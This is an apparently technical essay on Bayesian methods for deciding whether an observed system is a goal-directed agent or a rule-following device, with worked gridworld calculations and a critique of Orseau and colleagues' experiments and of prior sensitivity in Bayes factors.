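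They tested the method on simulated agents in mazes with five exits, where it predicted 44 percent of the next moves, compared with 20 percent for a Boltzmann model. This was an ideal case, because the agents followed the same kind of limited search that the method assumes. The gain was much smaller on human chess games. A neural network trained to imitate human moves, which is a device in Orseau and colleagues' sense, predicted 42.1 percent of them. Adding a search for winning moves with a fixed budget raised this to 43.6 percent, and inferring the budget raised it to 44.2 percent. The inferred budgets increased with the players' ratings and their time per move, as we would expect if the budgets measured real planning. But the search relied on the imitation network to suggest moves, so most of the predictive success came from imitating people's habits.

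### Planners that stop early

*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) applies a similar idea to plans that fail outright. In one of its mazes, an agent wants a blue gem behind locked doors, and each key opens only one door. The agent uses its first key on a door that brings it closer to the gem, then finds that it needed other keys and can no longer reach the gem. Under a near-optimal policy, every action now has the same value of zero, because the goal is out of reach. The hypothesis that the agent wants the blue gem therefore makes no useful prediction about what it will do next.

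In Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' model, the agent draws a random limit on how many states it will examine. It runs a somewhat noisy search from its current position and stops with a partial plan that leads to a promising state. It carries out this plan and makes a new one when the plan runs out or something unexpected happens.

The likelihood of a trajectory given one goal is now a sum over all the hidden plans the agent might have had. Each term is the probability of forming particular plans multiplied by the probability of the observed behavior given those plans. If the triangle walks five cells in the wrong direction, one bad plan can explain all five steps under the planning model, whereas under the ε policy each step is a separate error that lowers the likelihood.

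Zhi-Xuan and colleagues approximate the sum over possible plans by sampling, because there are too many plans to compute it exactly. Their algorithm keeps a set of guesses, each consisting of a goal and a partial plan, and reweights them as new observations arrive. It extends a partial plan only when the agent's behavior has gone beyond it, so it never has to solve the whole problem for every goal in advance.

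They compared it with inverse reinforcement learning based on Boltzmann noise. The figures below are for the maze with keys and three gems, after three quarters of each trajectory.

| Method | True goal ranked first | Start-up time |
|---|---|---|
| Limited planners | 74% | 3.3 seconds |
| Boltzmann noise | 33% | 3,326 seconds |
| Boltzmann noise, with trajectories known in advance | 80% | 150 seconds |

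The ordinary Boltzmann method did no better than guessing because its planning calculation hadn't converged even after 250,000 iterations. When given the trajectories in advance, which no real observer would have, it was slightly more accurate than the limited planners. In a taxi problem with only 125 states, it reached 92 percent, compared with 67 percent for the limited planners. So much of the limited planners' advantage was computational. The tests also favored the limited planners because the same planning model generated the non-optimal trajectories. In a small check with five people, the limited-planner method still ranked the true goal first in 79 percent of cases in the maze with gems.

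A further pilot study with eight people found a difference unrelated to speed. When an agent turned back to fetch a second key, people stopped believing that it was pursuing its earlier apparent goal, and the limited-planner model also stopped favoring that goal. The Boltzmann model continued to favor it, even with trajectories known in advance, because it treats turning back as another random error. Across ten trajectories, the limited-planner model's inferences had a correlation of 0.89 with people's judgments, compared with 0.51 for the Boltzmann model.

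To compare this model with devices, an observer would have to choose priors for the search budget and the search noise, and a rule of thumb for which states look promising. The observer would also need the total likelihood summed over goals, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues didn't report because they only wanted to rank the goals. The boundary between agents and devices would become less clear, because an agent with a budget of one step just moves to whichever neighboring cell looks best, which is hardly different from following a rule.

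### Acting on false beliefs

A system can also plan perfectly and still take the wrong route because it is mistaken about the world. Suppose the triangle walks five cells into a corridor that turns out to be a dead end, walks back, and then takes the ten remaining steps to its balloon. To an observer with a map, the first five moves are errors. With one optimal action at each step, the negative log-likelihood is 18.2 for the correct goal, still far better than the 27.7 for random movement. The error rate can therefore accommodate a detour of this length, but only by treating the five moves as errors without explaining them.

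Orseau and colleagues' general definition allows a better explanation, in which the triangle acted on a mistaken belief. The environment μ can be a mixture of possible environments, which the agent updates by Bayes' rule as it explores. If the triangle initially believed that the corridor was a shortcut, all 20 moves were optimal given what it knew. Even if the observer gives this belief a prior probability of only 0.1, the negative log-likelihood falls to 5.3. In the gridworld experiments, however, Orseau and colleagues calculated the optimal actions from the actual map, which ruled out explanations based on mistaken beliefs.

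The formula for the policy stays the same, but the optimal actions now depend on what the agent believes, so the observer has to average over its possible initial beliefs as well as its goals. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) writes this out for a Boltzmann policy, in which the probability of an action depends on the estimated cost of reaching the goal from the state the agent *believes* it is in. The computation required grows quickly. If the triangle might be wrong about ten walls, there are 1,024 possible maps, and a good plan has to account for what the triangle might learn along the way.

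Beliefs also make the agent class more flexible, because almost any goal can explain almost any behavior when paired with a suitable belief. Dennett's lectern raises the same problem. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies it for an agent's model of the world, which, like its rewards, can be only partly inferred from its behavior. As with goals, the observer has to set the prior weights of beliefs before seeing the behavior.

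### AutoToM and models built to order

In all of these methods, a person decides in advance whether the model of the agent should include beliefs, limited search or changing goals. *AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) automates part of this decision. Its program answers questions about what people in a story or video want or believe, and builds a separate model for each question.

A large language model first extracts the events and picks a minimal set of mental variables. It then generates a few values for each variable and estimates the probabilities that connect them, such as how likely an action is given a belief and a goal. The program combines these estimates by Bayes' rule. If the answer is too uncertain, the program tries adding a variable (a goal, a belief, an observation or a belief about another person's mind) or including an earlier moment of the story.

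In one example, a florist named Kavya sees fresh roses in her shop. A monkey then damages them without her knowledge, and she starts arranging them into a bouquet. The first model contains only the state of the shop, her observation and her belief, and it gives a probability of 0.50 that she believes the roses are fresh. The program then adds her action and her goal of making a beautiful bouquet. Someone with that goal would be unlikely to use roses she believed were damaged, so the probability rises to 0.97.

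Zhang and colleagues report that their program averaged 80.9 percent accuracy on five benchmarks. GPT-4o, the 2024 language model that supplied the program's estimates, averaged 63.4 percent when it answered the questions directly. The program reached 82.7 percent with models specified by hand, so building the models automatically lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points. Automatic model building took about 30 calls to the language model per question, whereas the closed formula for the gridworld requires only a count of optimal moves.

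AutoToM is far more flexible than a list of four balloons, but it scores each model by the certainty of the answer, minus a small penalty of 0.02 for each mental variable. As in inverse reinforcement learning, the score does not measure how well the model predicted the behavior, which is what the comparison between agents and devices requires.

The difference is easy to see because some of AutoToM's models are devices. Its simplest model explains an action by the state of the world alone, with no belief or goal, and adding a goal turns that device into an agent. But AutoToM adds the goal if this makes its answer more certain, even if the device predicted the action just as well. It also picks the model after seeing the behavior, which avoids most of the automatic Occam penalty. To restore the penalty, an observer would have to average over all the models AutoToM might have chosen, using weights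 set in advance. With 30 possible models for each moment, a story with ten moments has about 590 trillion combinations.

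## Computing the probability of agency, and how it changes with the observer's assumptions

For any trajectory, the observer can now compute two likelihoods, one from the mixture of agents and one from the mixture of devices. Orseau and colleagues put both into a single larger mixture, with a prior of one half each:

total likelihood = ½ × M(agents) + ½ × M(devices)

The posterior probability of the agent class is the share of this total that comes from the agents. The two halves cancel, which leaves

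P(agent) = M(agents) / (M(agents) + M(devices))

With these equal priors, the posterior odds for agency are M(agents) / M(devices), a ratio called the *Bayes factor*. It equals e raised to the negative log-likelihood for devices minus that for agents, so a difference of 3 means odds of about 20 to 1.

### Ten steps along a corridor

The triangle has just moved right and faces an empty cell in a narrow corridor. It moves right ten more times. One balloon is farther ahead, and the other three are behind the triangle. The recording ends before the triangle reaches any of them.

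For the devices, all ten moves occur in one context (an empty cell in front and "right" as the last action). The likelihood of ten identical actions in one context is 6 / (11 × 12 × 13), or 1/286.

For the balloon ahead, moving right is the only optimal action at every step, and the likelihood of ten optimal moves out of ten is 1/11. For each balloon behind, all ten moves are errors, and the likelihood is 1/649,539. The agent mixture is the average over the four goals:

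(1/11 + 3/649,539) / 4 ≈ 1/44

The posterior is then

P(agent) = (1/44) / (1/44 + 1/286) = 286/330 ≈ 0.87

This corresponds to odds of 6.5 to 1 for agency. They build up gradually:

| Move | Probability of "right" under the agents | Probability of "right" under the devices | Odds for agency afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 1.11 |
| 3 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 1.39 |
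| 5 | 0.81 | 0.63 | 2.36 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.77 | 6.50 |

The first move doesn't favor either the agent or the device explanation. After that, both mixtures predict that the triangle will keep moving right, but the agent mixture gives this a higher probability.

### Ten steps around a block

In the second example, the triangle loops through a two-by-two block of cells on an open floor, repeating the moves right, down, left, up for ten moves in total. Just before the recording began, it had moved up. The four balloons are in the far corners of the room.

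The triangle always faces an empty cell, so its last action determines the context. There are four contexts, and the triangle always does the same thing in each. Two of them come up three times and two come up twice, so the device mixture's likelihood is

1/20 × 1/20 × 1/10 × 1/10 = 1/40,000

With no walls in the way, two actions are optimal for each balloon at every step. For the balloon in the upper right corner, for example, they are up and right. The ten moves consist of three right, three down, two left and two up, so six of them are optimal for the lower right corner, four for the upper left and five for each of the other two. Since two actions are optimal and two are not, every step contributes a factor of 1/2 in either case. For a goal with five optimal moves the likelihood is

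(1/2)^10 × 1/11 × 1/252 ≈ 0.00000035

With four or six optimal moves, the 252 becomes 210 and the likelihood is about 4.2 in ten million. The average over the four goals is about 3.9 in ten million. The device mixture's likelihood is 250 in ten million, so the odds are 65 to 1 in favor of a device and P(device) is about 0.98. Random moves would produce this trajectory with probability 9.5 in ten million, so the agent mixture assigns it a lower likelihood than chance does.

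### What the probability means

An observer can score each mixture by adding up the logarithms of the probabilities it gave to the next action at each step. Kass and Raftery (1995) point out in *Bayes Factors* that the logarithm of the Bayes factor is the difference between the two mixtures' scores. This interpretation doesn't require either model to be true. The Bayes factor of 6.5 in the corridor means that the agent mixture gave the whole sequence of moves 6.5 times the probability that the device mixture did. On Kass and Raftery's rough scale, a Bayes factor between 3 and 20 is "positive" evidence and one between 20 and 150 is "strong", so the corridor gives positive evidence for agency and the block gives strong evidence against it.

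The 0.87 is harder to interpret as a probability, because the experimenter scripts the triangle's moves in the gridworld and so neither explanation is literally true. *New Semantics for Bayesian Inference* (2018) argues that scientists routinely assign probabilities to hypotheses they know to be false. This is puzzling because the axioms of probability give such hypotheses probability 0, which no evidence can raise. The paper discusses two solutions. A hypothesis's probability can be the probability that it is the closest to the truth of those considered, or it can be conditional on the supposition that one of them is true. The second reading suits Orseau and colleagues' assumption that one of the two mixtures explains the trajectory. On that reading, 0.87 is the probability that the agent mixture produced the triangle's moves, supposing that one of the two mixtures did.

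P(agent) is the probability that a system is an agent, not its degree of agency. If the triangle keeps moving right along a longer corridor, P(agent) rises from 0.87 after 10 steps to 0.95 after 20 and 0.998 after 100, though its behavior stays the same. In Orseau and colleagues' experiments, a triangle that takes 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away gets higher odds for agency than one that goes straight to its balloon. A lookup table and a search program that make the same moves get the same P(agent), so it doesn't describe the mechanism behind the moves.

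Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, use such odds to measure how goal-directed a policy is. They score a complete policy instead of a trajectory, so the score does not grow with observation time. In one version, they compare two ways of generating a policy. The first picks a policy at random, and the second picks a random reward function and then a near-optimal policy for it. A policy's goal-directedness is its probability under the second procedure divided by its probability under the first. This ratio is hard to compute directly, so they train a classifier to tell the two kinds of policy apart and convert its probability into odds.

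Xu and Rivera tested classifiers of goal-directedness on 10,000 small random environments, using optimal policies for half and random policies for the rest. The most useful clue was whether a policy stayed in its current state, which policies rated as more goal-directed tended to avoid. But this measure also depends on a prior. Xu and Rivera consider a third procedure, which favors farsighted policies because it puts rewards on only some states or transitions. The same policy can get a different score depending on which two procedures the observer compares.

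### Varying the assumptions

The observer in both examples made several assumptions that another observer might not make. The table shows how much some of them affect the probability of agency. Each row changes only the assumption named.

| Assumption | Corridor: P(agent) | Block: P(device) |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| 100 possible goals instead of 4 | 0.21 | 0.98 |
| Devices with the agents' noise model | 0.50 | 0.999 |
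| Device table keyed to position | 0.99996 | 0.98 |
| Prior of 0.01 for the class that came out ahead | 0.06 | 0.39 |

The last row uses a prior of 0.01, or prior odds of 1 to 99. The posterior odds are then 6.5/99, or about 0.066, which is a probability of 0.06. This observer would have to watch the triangle move right 47 times before agency became the more probable explanation.

The number of goals matters in the corridor because only one of them fits. If there are N goals and N − 1 of them lie behind the triangle, the agent mixture's likelihood after T steps is about 1 / (N × (T + 1)), because the other goals contribute almost nothing. Dividing by the device mixture's likelihood gives

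odds for agency ≈ (T + 2)(T + 3) / (6N)

For ten steps and four goals, the odds of agent to device are 156/24, or 6.5. With 100 goals they are 156/600, or 0.26, so the observer favors the device explanation for the same moves. The odds become even after 22 steps, since 24 × 25 = 600. In the block example, the number of goals makes no difference if the 100 balloons are spread evenly over the same four corners of the room, because no balloon fits the moves well and the average stays the same.

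The odds in the corridor grow with the square of T because the two classes handle noise differently, although the growth looks like steadily accumulating evidence for a goal. After n moves to the right, the agent mixture gives another move to the right a probability of about (n + 1)/(n + 2), while the device mixture, which has more to learn, gives it only (n + 1)/(n + 4).

We can remove this difference by giving the devices the agents' noise model. In each context, a device now prescribes one of the four actions, with equal prior weight on each, and deviates from it at a single unknown error rate with a flat prior. The device mixture's likelihood in the corridor then rises from 1/286 to about 1/44. With four goals, the two mixtures have exactly the same likelihood, because averaging over four actions is now the same calculation as averaging over four goals. With N goals, the odds for agency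 stay at about 4/N however far the triangle moves, so an observer who considers 100 possible goals would favor the device explanation by about 25 to 1.

Keying the table to position has the opposite effect. The general definition allows a device to react to where the triangle is instead of what it faces. If it does, every cell of the corridor is a new context, and the device mixture gives each move a probability of 1/4. The likelihood of the ten moves falls to 1/1,048,576, and the odds for agency rise to about 23,800 to 1. In the block example, the triangle keeps returning to the same four cells, so the table learns to predict its moves as quickly as before.

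### Fit and spread

A Bayes factor depends on how well the best hypothesis in each class fits and on the Occam penalty each class incurs for spreading its prior. In the corridor, the best hypotheses fit equally well, since the ten moves have probability 1 both for an agent that wants the balloon ahead and makes no errors and for a device that always keeps moving right. The Bayes factor of 6.5 therefore comes entirely from the Occam penalties. The agent class spreads its prior over four goals and all error rates, which lowers its likelihood to 1/44, while the device class spreads its prior over more possibilities, which lowers its likelihood to 1/286.

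For the block, the best device again gives the trajectory a probability of 1, but the best agent hypothesis, an agent heading for the lower right corner with an error rate of 0.4, gives it a probability of only 1.2 in a million. Spreading the prior over each class's hypotheses lowers the trajectory's probability by a factor of 40,000 for devices and only 3 for agents, but the device class is still favored by 65 to 1. This is why the block's column in the table hardly changes until the observer becomes very skeptical of devices.

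Random movement can even look like agency, because the device class spreads its probability over more possible behaviors. Suppose the triangle makes 100 random moves in a long corridor, and each of the four actions happens to come up 25 times, divided as evenly as possible among the four contexts. The agent class can represent this with a single error rate of 0.75, while the device class has to fit three free probabilities in each of the four contexts. The negative log-likelihood is 140.9 for the agents and 151.3 for the devices, so the odds favor agency by more than 30,000 to 1. The devices do better in mazes where some cells have one optimal action and others have two, because no single error rate then makes an agent move at random in every cell. On 100 random moves in the published gridworld, P(device) was 0.92.

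### Why more data doesn't remove the influence of the prior

The common defense of Bayesian methods, that enough data makes the prior irrelevant, usually holds for comparing hypotheses within a class but can fail for comparing the classes themselves. After ten steps in the corridor, the balloon ahead has more than 99.99 percent of the weight within the agent class if there are four goals, and 99.8 percent if there are 100. Two observers with these different priors would agree on the triangle's goal if it is an agent, but the first would put the probability that it is an agent at 0.87 and the second at 0.21.

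Kass and Raftery explain why the prior matters more in comparing models than in estimating a parameter. With a large sample, the likelihood concentrates around the best-fitting parameter value. The prior is nearly constant there, so it cancels when the observer rescales the posterior to add up to 1. It does not cancel when the observer compares models, because each model's likelihood is approximately the likelihood at the best-fitting value, times the width of the region that still fits, times the prior density there. If the observer makes a model's prior ten times as wide, the density falls to a tenth, and so does the model's likelihood, however large the sample.

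*The good, the bad, and the ugly* (Yang and Zhu, 2018) uses a coin example to show that priors can still affect the comparison as the data become unlimited. The coin is fair, and two hypotheses place uniform priors on its probability of heads, one between 0.4 and 0.6 and the other between 0 and 1. Both ranges include the true value. As the number of tosses goes to infinity, the probability of the narrower hypothesis settles at 5/6, because its prior is five times as dense at the true value.

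Widening a model's priors can greatly reduce its Bayes factor. Thorngren, Sing and Mukherjee (2025), in *Bayesian Model Comparison and Significance*, fitted simulated data with two models, one with an upward or downward trend and one without. When the priors had a standard deviation of 2, the Bayes factor for a trend was 2,465. Increasing the standard deviation to 1,000 reduced it to 9.89, although the parameter estimates hardly changed. An extremely wide prior can make any model lose, which Kass and Raftery call Bartlett's paradox. Similarly, an observer who tries to be open-minded by giving every conceivable goal equal weight makes it almost impossible for anything to count as an agent.

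The comparison between agents and devices uses total negative log-likelihoods, and the prior can add a constant to these that does not shrink with evidence. In the corridor, going from 4 goals to 100 adds ln 25, about 3.2, to the agents' total, whether after ten steps or ten thousand. Orseau and colleagues write that the "subjective prior bias quickly vanishes with evidence", but they are discussing a mixture of all computable devices. The statement is true of that mixture's predictions, because its total exceeds that of the right device by at most a constant, so the average excess per step shrinks toward zero.

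Evidence can still overcome a prior if one class keeps predicting better than the other. In the original corridor, the odds grow with the square of T, so the factor of 25 eventually stops mattering. When the devices have the agents' noise model, the odds don't grow, so the prior determines the result however long the trajectory is.

### When every hypothesis is wrong

Another problem is that the posterior usually goes to 0 or 1, rather than staying near one half, even when neither class contains a good description of the system.

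Suppose the triangle tosses a fair coin at every junction to decide between left and right. The observer considers only one agent, which turns left with probability 0.6, and only one device, which turns right with probability 0.6. The two hypotheses are equally wrong. Each left turn multiplies the odds for agency by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each right turn divides them by 1.5. If the triangle turns left 515 times out of 1,000, the 30 extra left turns multiply the odds for agency by 1.5 to the power of 30, or about 190,000, even though a fair coin produces at least 515 left turns in more than one in six such runs.

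Yang and Zhu call this the fair-coin paradox. The posterior lies between 0.01 and 0.99 only if the numbers of left and right turns differ by at most 10. That limit stays the same as the trajectory gets longer, but the typical difference grows with the square root of the number of turns. After 1,000 turns, the posterior is still between 0.01 and 0.99 in 27 percent of runs, and after a million turns in only 0.9 percent. In the remaining runs the observer is nearly certain, half the time of the agent and half the time of the device.

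If one hypothesis is closer to the truth, its posterior probability will eventually approach 1, but this can take a long time. Yang and Zhu compared two hypotheses that predicted probabilities of 0.42 and 0.6 when the true value was 0.5. After 1,000 tosses, the worse hypothesis, 0.6, had a posterior above 0.99 in 14.8 percent of runs. They describe the method as overconfident before it becomes reliable. The problem disappears if both predictions are too low or both are too high, as with 0.4 and 0.42.

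In evolutionary biology, Bayesian methods often give a family tree of species a probability close to 100 percent, and then give a conflicting tree a similar probability after a small change in the data or the model. Oelrich, Ding and colleagues (2020), in *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?*, found the same pattern in economics and neuroscience. In a well-known comparison of nine versions of a macroeconomic model, one version had a posterior probability of 0.99. Oelrich and colleagues resampled the data 1,000 times, keeping blocks of consecutive observations together. In 35 percent of the resampled datasets, some version had a posterior above 0.99, but five different versions reached that level across those datasets.

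They then showed mathematically that, in linear regression, a Bayes factor varies more from one dataset to another when the models approximate the truth in very different ways, when they are flexible in ways they don't share, and when they underestimate how noisy the data are.

Agents and devices seem to meet the first two conditions almost by design. A route to a balloon and a set of local habits are very different approximations, and the agents' goals and error rate have little in common with the 72 free probabilities in the gridworld's table of 24 contexts. The third condition is less of a concern, because both classes learn from the trajectory how much noise to expect. Given the coin-tossing triangle, for example, the gridworld's device mixture would soon learn to give left and right equal probability. But a triangle with a memory, or with a goal other than a balloon, could follow a pattern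 that neither class can learn. A posterior of 0.999 would then mean only that one class had predicted the trajectory better than the other, even though both described it poorly.

An observer can check for this by comparing both mixtures with a simple baseline such as random choice, as we did for the block. The observer can also copy Oelrich and colleagues' resampling by cutting a long trajectory into segments and seeing whether the result holds when some segments are repeated and others left out.

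### Is the dependence on priors a flaw?

Orseau and colleagues define agency relative to an observer, so two observers who know different things should assign different probabilities to it. An observer who knows that the maze contains only four things worth reaching makes a riskier prediction than one who allows for 100. If the triangle heads straight for one of the four, the first observer should therefore treat this as stronger evidence of agency.

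*Prior sensitivity in theory testing* (2010) defends Bayes factors in psychology by arguing that the prior is as much a part of the model as the equations are. A psychological theory often implies which parameter values are likely, unlikely or impossible, and the prior expresses this. A method that ignored the prior would therefore ignore part of the theory.

*Bayes Factors for Those who Hate Bayes Factors, Part II* defends sensitivity to the prior on more technical grounds, arguing that the result would otherwise depend on how the observer divides up the data. In the corridor, the first five moves give odds of 2.36. By then the observer has shifted nearly all the weight to the balloon ahead and has learned that errors are rare. With these updated weights, the next five moves multiply the odds by 2.75, which gives the same 6.5 as analyzing all ten at once. If the observer had returned to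 the original weights after five moves, the result would have been 2.36 × 2.36, or about 5.6.

I think these replies work for some of the assumptions in the table but not for others.

An observer may have real beliefs about the number of goals, the prior probability of agency and what a device can react to. However, the uniform prior over a device's action probabilities gives a simple formula but implies something few people would believe, that a device that picks almost evenly among four actions is as plausible as one that nearly always does the same thing.

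Another standard default, the Jeffreys prior, puts more weight on probabilities near 0 and 1. Under this prior, an action that has occurred k times in n visits to a context has a probability of (k + ½) / (n + 2) on the next visit. If the observer uses the Jeffreys prior for both the devices' action probabilities and the agents' error rate, the odds for agency in the corridor become about (T + 1)/N. For ten steps and four goals, that is 2.75, and P(agent) falls from 0.87 to 0.73. If the observer uses it only for the devices, P(agent) is 0.59. With 100 goals and the Jeffreys prior for both classes, the odds become even after 99 steps instead of 22. Observers who agree about everything in the world can still get these different results because they chose different default priors.

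Thorngren and colleagues write that the Occam penalty is only as well motivated as the prior behind it. Hu and McEwen (2026), in *Efficient prior sensitivity analysis for Bayesian model comparison*, add that the penalty and the sensitivity to priors come from the same mechanism, so an observer can't keep one and discard the other. The usual advice is to repeat the comparison with other reasonable priors. This can take a lot of computation for complicated models, so Hu and McEwen provide a way to reuse the results of the first analysis, which reduced the computation by a factor of up to 6,000 in a cosmological example. In the gridworld, the formulas make the comparison easy to repeat. Kass and Raftery suggest halving and doubling the quantities that define a prior. P(agent) is 0.93 with two goals in the corridor and 0.76 with eight, so the conclusion holds across this range, although it doesn't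 hold with 100 goals.

The observer also has to vary the list of hypotheses, because adding a single goal can reverse the result. In the block example, suppose the observer adds a fifth goal, "keep circling this block", with the same weight as the other four. The general definition of a utility function allows this. Each of the ten moves is then the only optimal action for the new goal, which has a likelihood of 1/11. The agent mixture's likelihood rises to about 1/55, and the odds go from 65 to 1 against agency to about 730 to 1 in favor. A prior weight of only 1 in 3,700 for this goal within the agent class would make the odds even.

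## The gridworld experiments

Orseau and colleagues tried their method on six trajectories in a single maze with red, green, blue and magenta balloons at fixed places. They steered the triangle themselves, except on one run, where it moved at random. They compared the four equally weighted goals with the table of 24 contexts, giving each class a prior of one half. They also describe priors over all computable devices and goals, which favor short or fast programs, but didn't use them in the maze.

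The table shows negative log-likelihoods, so the class with the lower number predicted the trajectory better. The run with a change of goal appears twice because Orseau and colleagues scored it with two versions of the agent class.

| Trajectory | Device | Agent | Favored class | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | device | 19.47 |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | agent | 6.85 |
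| To the blue balloon in 66 steps, where 36 suffice | 83.53 | 72.04 | agent | 11.49 |
| Following walls | 20.09 | 45.55 | device | 25.46 |
| Changing goals, scored with fixed-goal agents | 64.49 | 92.14 | device | 27.66 |
| Changing goals, scored with the switching prior | 64.49 | 30.30 | agent | 34.18 |
| 100 random steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | device | 2.47 |

A difference of 2.47 means odds of about 12 to 1, and a difference of 6.85 means odds of about 940 to 1.

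### Circles and walls

We can reproduce the device score for the circling triangle almost exactly. In 25 steps around a two-by-two block, the triangle visits one context seven times and three contexts six times each, and it always takes the same action in a given context. The device formula gives this behavior a likelihood of 1 in 71 million, or a negative log-likelihood of 18.08. The published 18.01 is probably a misprint, because Orseau and colleagues also report the negative logarithm of the agents' posterior as 19.40, which is 37.48 minus 18.08.

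The agents do badly because, as in the ten-step example, circling brings the triangle no closer to any balloon. For every goal, 12 or 13 of the 25 moves are optimal. Predicting whether each move is optimal alone adds 18.7 to the agents' negative log-likelihood, more than the devices' entire score. The agents' total of 37.48 is worse than the 34.66 for choosing every move at random.

The wall-following triangle goes straight until it meets a wall and then turns right. The results strongly favor a device here too, but the published numbers are inconsistent. The two log likelihoods differ by 25.46, while the negative log posterior for the agents is 17.24. With equal priors these should be nearly identical, as they are for the other trajectories. At least one of the numbers must be wrong, and it isn't clear from the published results which. The conclusion is the same either way, since the odds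 for a device are about 31 million to 1 if the posterior is right and more than 100 billion to 1 if the likelihoods are.

Orseau and colleagues remark that someone might be tempted to say of this triangle that "it wants to avoid walls", but that it seems to lose its agency once a simple rule describes it. The calculation doesn't test the wall-avoiding explanation, because all four goals it considers are to reach a balloon. It shows only that a rule predicts wall-following better than the desire for a balloon does. A goal involving walls might have won, just as the goal "keep circling this block" would win for the circling triangle.

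### Direct and indirect routes

The agent score for the direct route to the magenta balloon is 11.31, the sum of three terms. The first two reflect the observer's uncertainty about which balloon the triangle wants (ln 4) and how often it errs (ln 20). The third might come from ten steps at which two moves are equally good (10 × ln 2). Orseau and colleagues don't state the number of steps in the route, but 19 would fit, for example.

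The devices also predict this route fairly well, because most of it repeats the same move in the same context, so the difference is only 6.85. If an observer considered nearly 3,800 equally weighted goals instead of four, and none of the extra goals fit the route, the two explanations would be about equally probable.

The 66-step route to the blue balloon gives stronger evidence of agency, although the triangle makes many mistakes. Every move into a neighboring cell changes the distance to the balloon by exactly one step. The triangle starts 36 steps away, so if it never bumped into a wall, it made 51 moves toward the balloon and 15 away from it. An error rate of about 0.23 describes this well. The agents score 72.04, compared with 91.50 for random moves.

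The devices score 83.53, only a modest improvement on chance, because the tables don't record the triangle's position. Orseau and colleagues attribute the result to the difficulty of reaching the blue balloon, which makes up for the triangle's errors, but the length of the route also matters.

### A change of goal

On the fifth trajectory, the triangle heads for one balloon, turns away before reaching it and goes to the green one. If every agent must keep a single goal, the odds favor a device by about a trillion to 1, because any one goal makes a long stretch of the route look like a mistake. When Orseau and colleagues also allow agents that change goals, the odds favor an agent by about 700 trillion to 1. The trajectory and the device class are the same in both calculations, so the reversal is due only to the larger agent class.

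The experiments used the switching prior for this trajectory alone, on the grounds that it makes little difference for the others. But this means choosing the hypothesis class after seeing the behavior, which can make almost any explanation win. The observer can avoid this problem by including both versions of the agent class from the start and giving each half of the agents' prior. This raises the agents' negative log-likelihood by at most ln 2, or 0.69 nats, compared with the better version. The agent explanation would still win by more than 33 nats on this trajectory and by more than 6 on the direct route.

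A harder problem to fix is that only the agents got this extension. A device could also switch tables partway through, using the same mathematics. We don't know how much of the gap this would close.

Orseau and colleagues also plot how the probability of each goal changes during the run. From step 3 to step 19, the triangle seems to be heading for a balloon other than the magenta one, but the observer can't yet tell which of the other three is its goal. Magenta becomes less likely at step 10, when the triangle enters a corridor. Much later, the green balloon becomes the nearly certain goal only after the triangle has entered the middle corridor. This account contradicts their introduction to the same run, which names magenta as the first target. They also describe the triangle as later moving away from the blue balloon, so the first target was probably blue.

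### A hundred random moves

Orseau and colleagues published how many times the triangle took each action in each context during the random run. The triangle visited only eight of the 24 contexts. The last two columns show how much each context adds to the negative log-likelihood under the device mixture and under chance.

| Cell in front, last action | Up | Down | Left | Right | Devices | Chance |
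|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| empty, down | 2 | 2 | 3 | 8 | 20.82 | 20.79 |
| empty, left | 4 | 5 | 2 | 5 | 24.10 | 22.18 |
| empty, right | 3 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 24.28 | 23.57 |
| empty, up | 5 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 24.10 | 22.18 |
| wall, down | 4 | 6 | 2 | 3 | 22.36 | 20.79 |
| wall, left | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 8.93 | 8.32 |
| wall, right | 0 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 13.49 | 13.86 |
| wall, up | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 3.56 | 5.55 |

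The device column adds up to 141.64, exactly the published score. The counts add up to 99, probably because the first move has no previous action and so no context.

The published posterior for this run is 0.92 for a device. But choosing among the four actions with equal probability would score 138.63 on 100 moves, or 137.24 on the 99 in the table, which is better than both classes. If the observer adds pure chance as a third hypothesis and gives all three the same prior, the figure for 100 moves leads to a posterior of about 95 percent for chance, less than 5 percent for devices and 0.4 percent for agents. The 0.92 therefore doesn't show that a device explains the random moves. Orseau and colleagues write that this behavior is hard to explain either way, but a reader couldn't tell that from the posterior alone.

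The devices' lead over the agents also depends on the coincidence that all four moves in the last row of the table were to the right. More than half the time, four random moves would include one action twice and two others once each. If that had happened and nothing else had changed, the devices would have scored 144.12, practically the same as the agents' 144.11, so another random run could easily have favored the agents.

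The agents do worse than chance because no single error rate describes random movement in every cell. The best value was around 0.6, a compromise between the 0.75 that fits cells with one optimal action and the 0.5 that fits cells with two.

### Illustration or validation?

Orseau and colleagues write in the abstract of the 2018 paper that the trajectories "illustrate" the method, and in the conclusion that the approach "was validated". I think the evidence supports only the first description. They made most of the trajectories to fit clear intuitions about what an agent or a device would do, and the method's results matched those intuitions. This is useful to know, because calling the circling triangle an agent would have counted against the method. But it doesn't show how often the method would be wrong about a system whose nature wasn't obvious in advance.

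The setting also made the task easier because the triangle's targets were always among the four goals, so the observer never encountered an agent with an unexpected goal. The experiments used only one maze, although the layout determines how many contexts the triangle encounters and how often two moves are equally good. They also included no human ratings, though Orseau and colleagues write that it would be informative to find out how well their definition matches human judgments.

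The device class was also a weak competitor on the longer routes, because it left out devices that track their position. *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data* (Wilson and Collins, 2019) warns psychologists against this kind of comparison and advises them to put as much effort into competing models as into the favored one, and to make sure that each has a real chance of explaining the behavior.

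### Testing the method on known agents and devices

A better test would use systems whose nature the experimenter already knows. Psychologists call this *model recovery*. The experimenter simulates data from each model, fits all the models to each simulated dataset, and counts how often the model that produced the data comes out best. For agents and devices, the test could go as follows:

1. Generate many random mazes, each with its own balloons and starting cell.
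2. In half of the mazes, pick a goal and an error rate, and let a simulated agent move. In the other half, pick a table and let a simulated device move.
3. Calculate P(agent) for every trajectory without using any information about where it came from.
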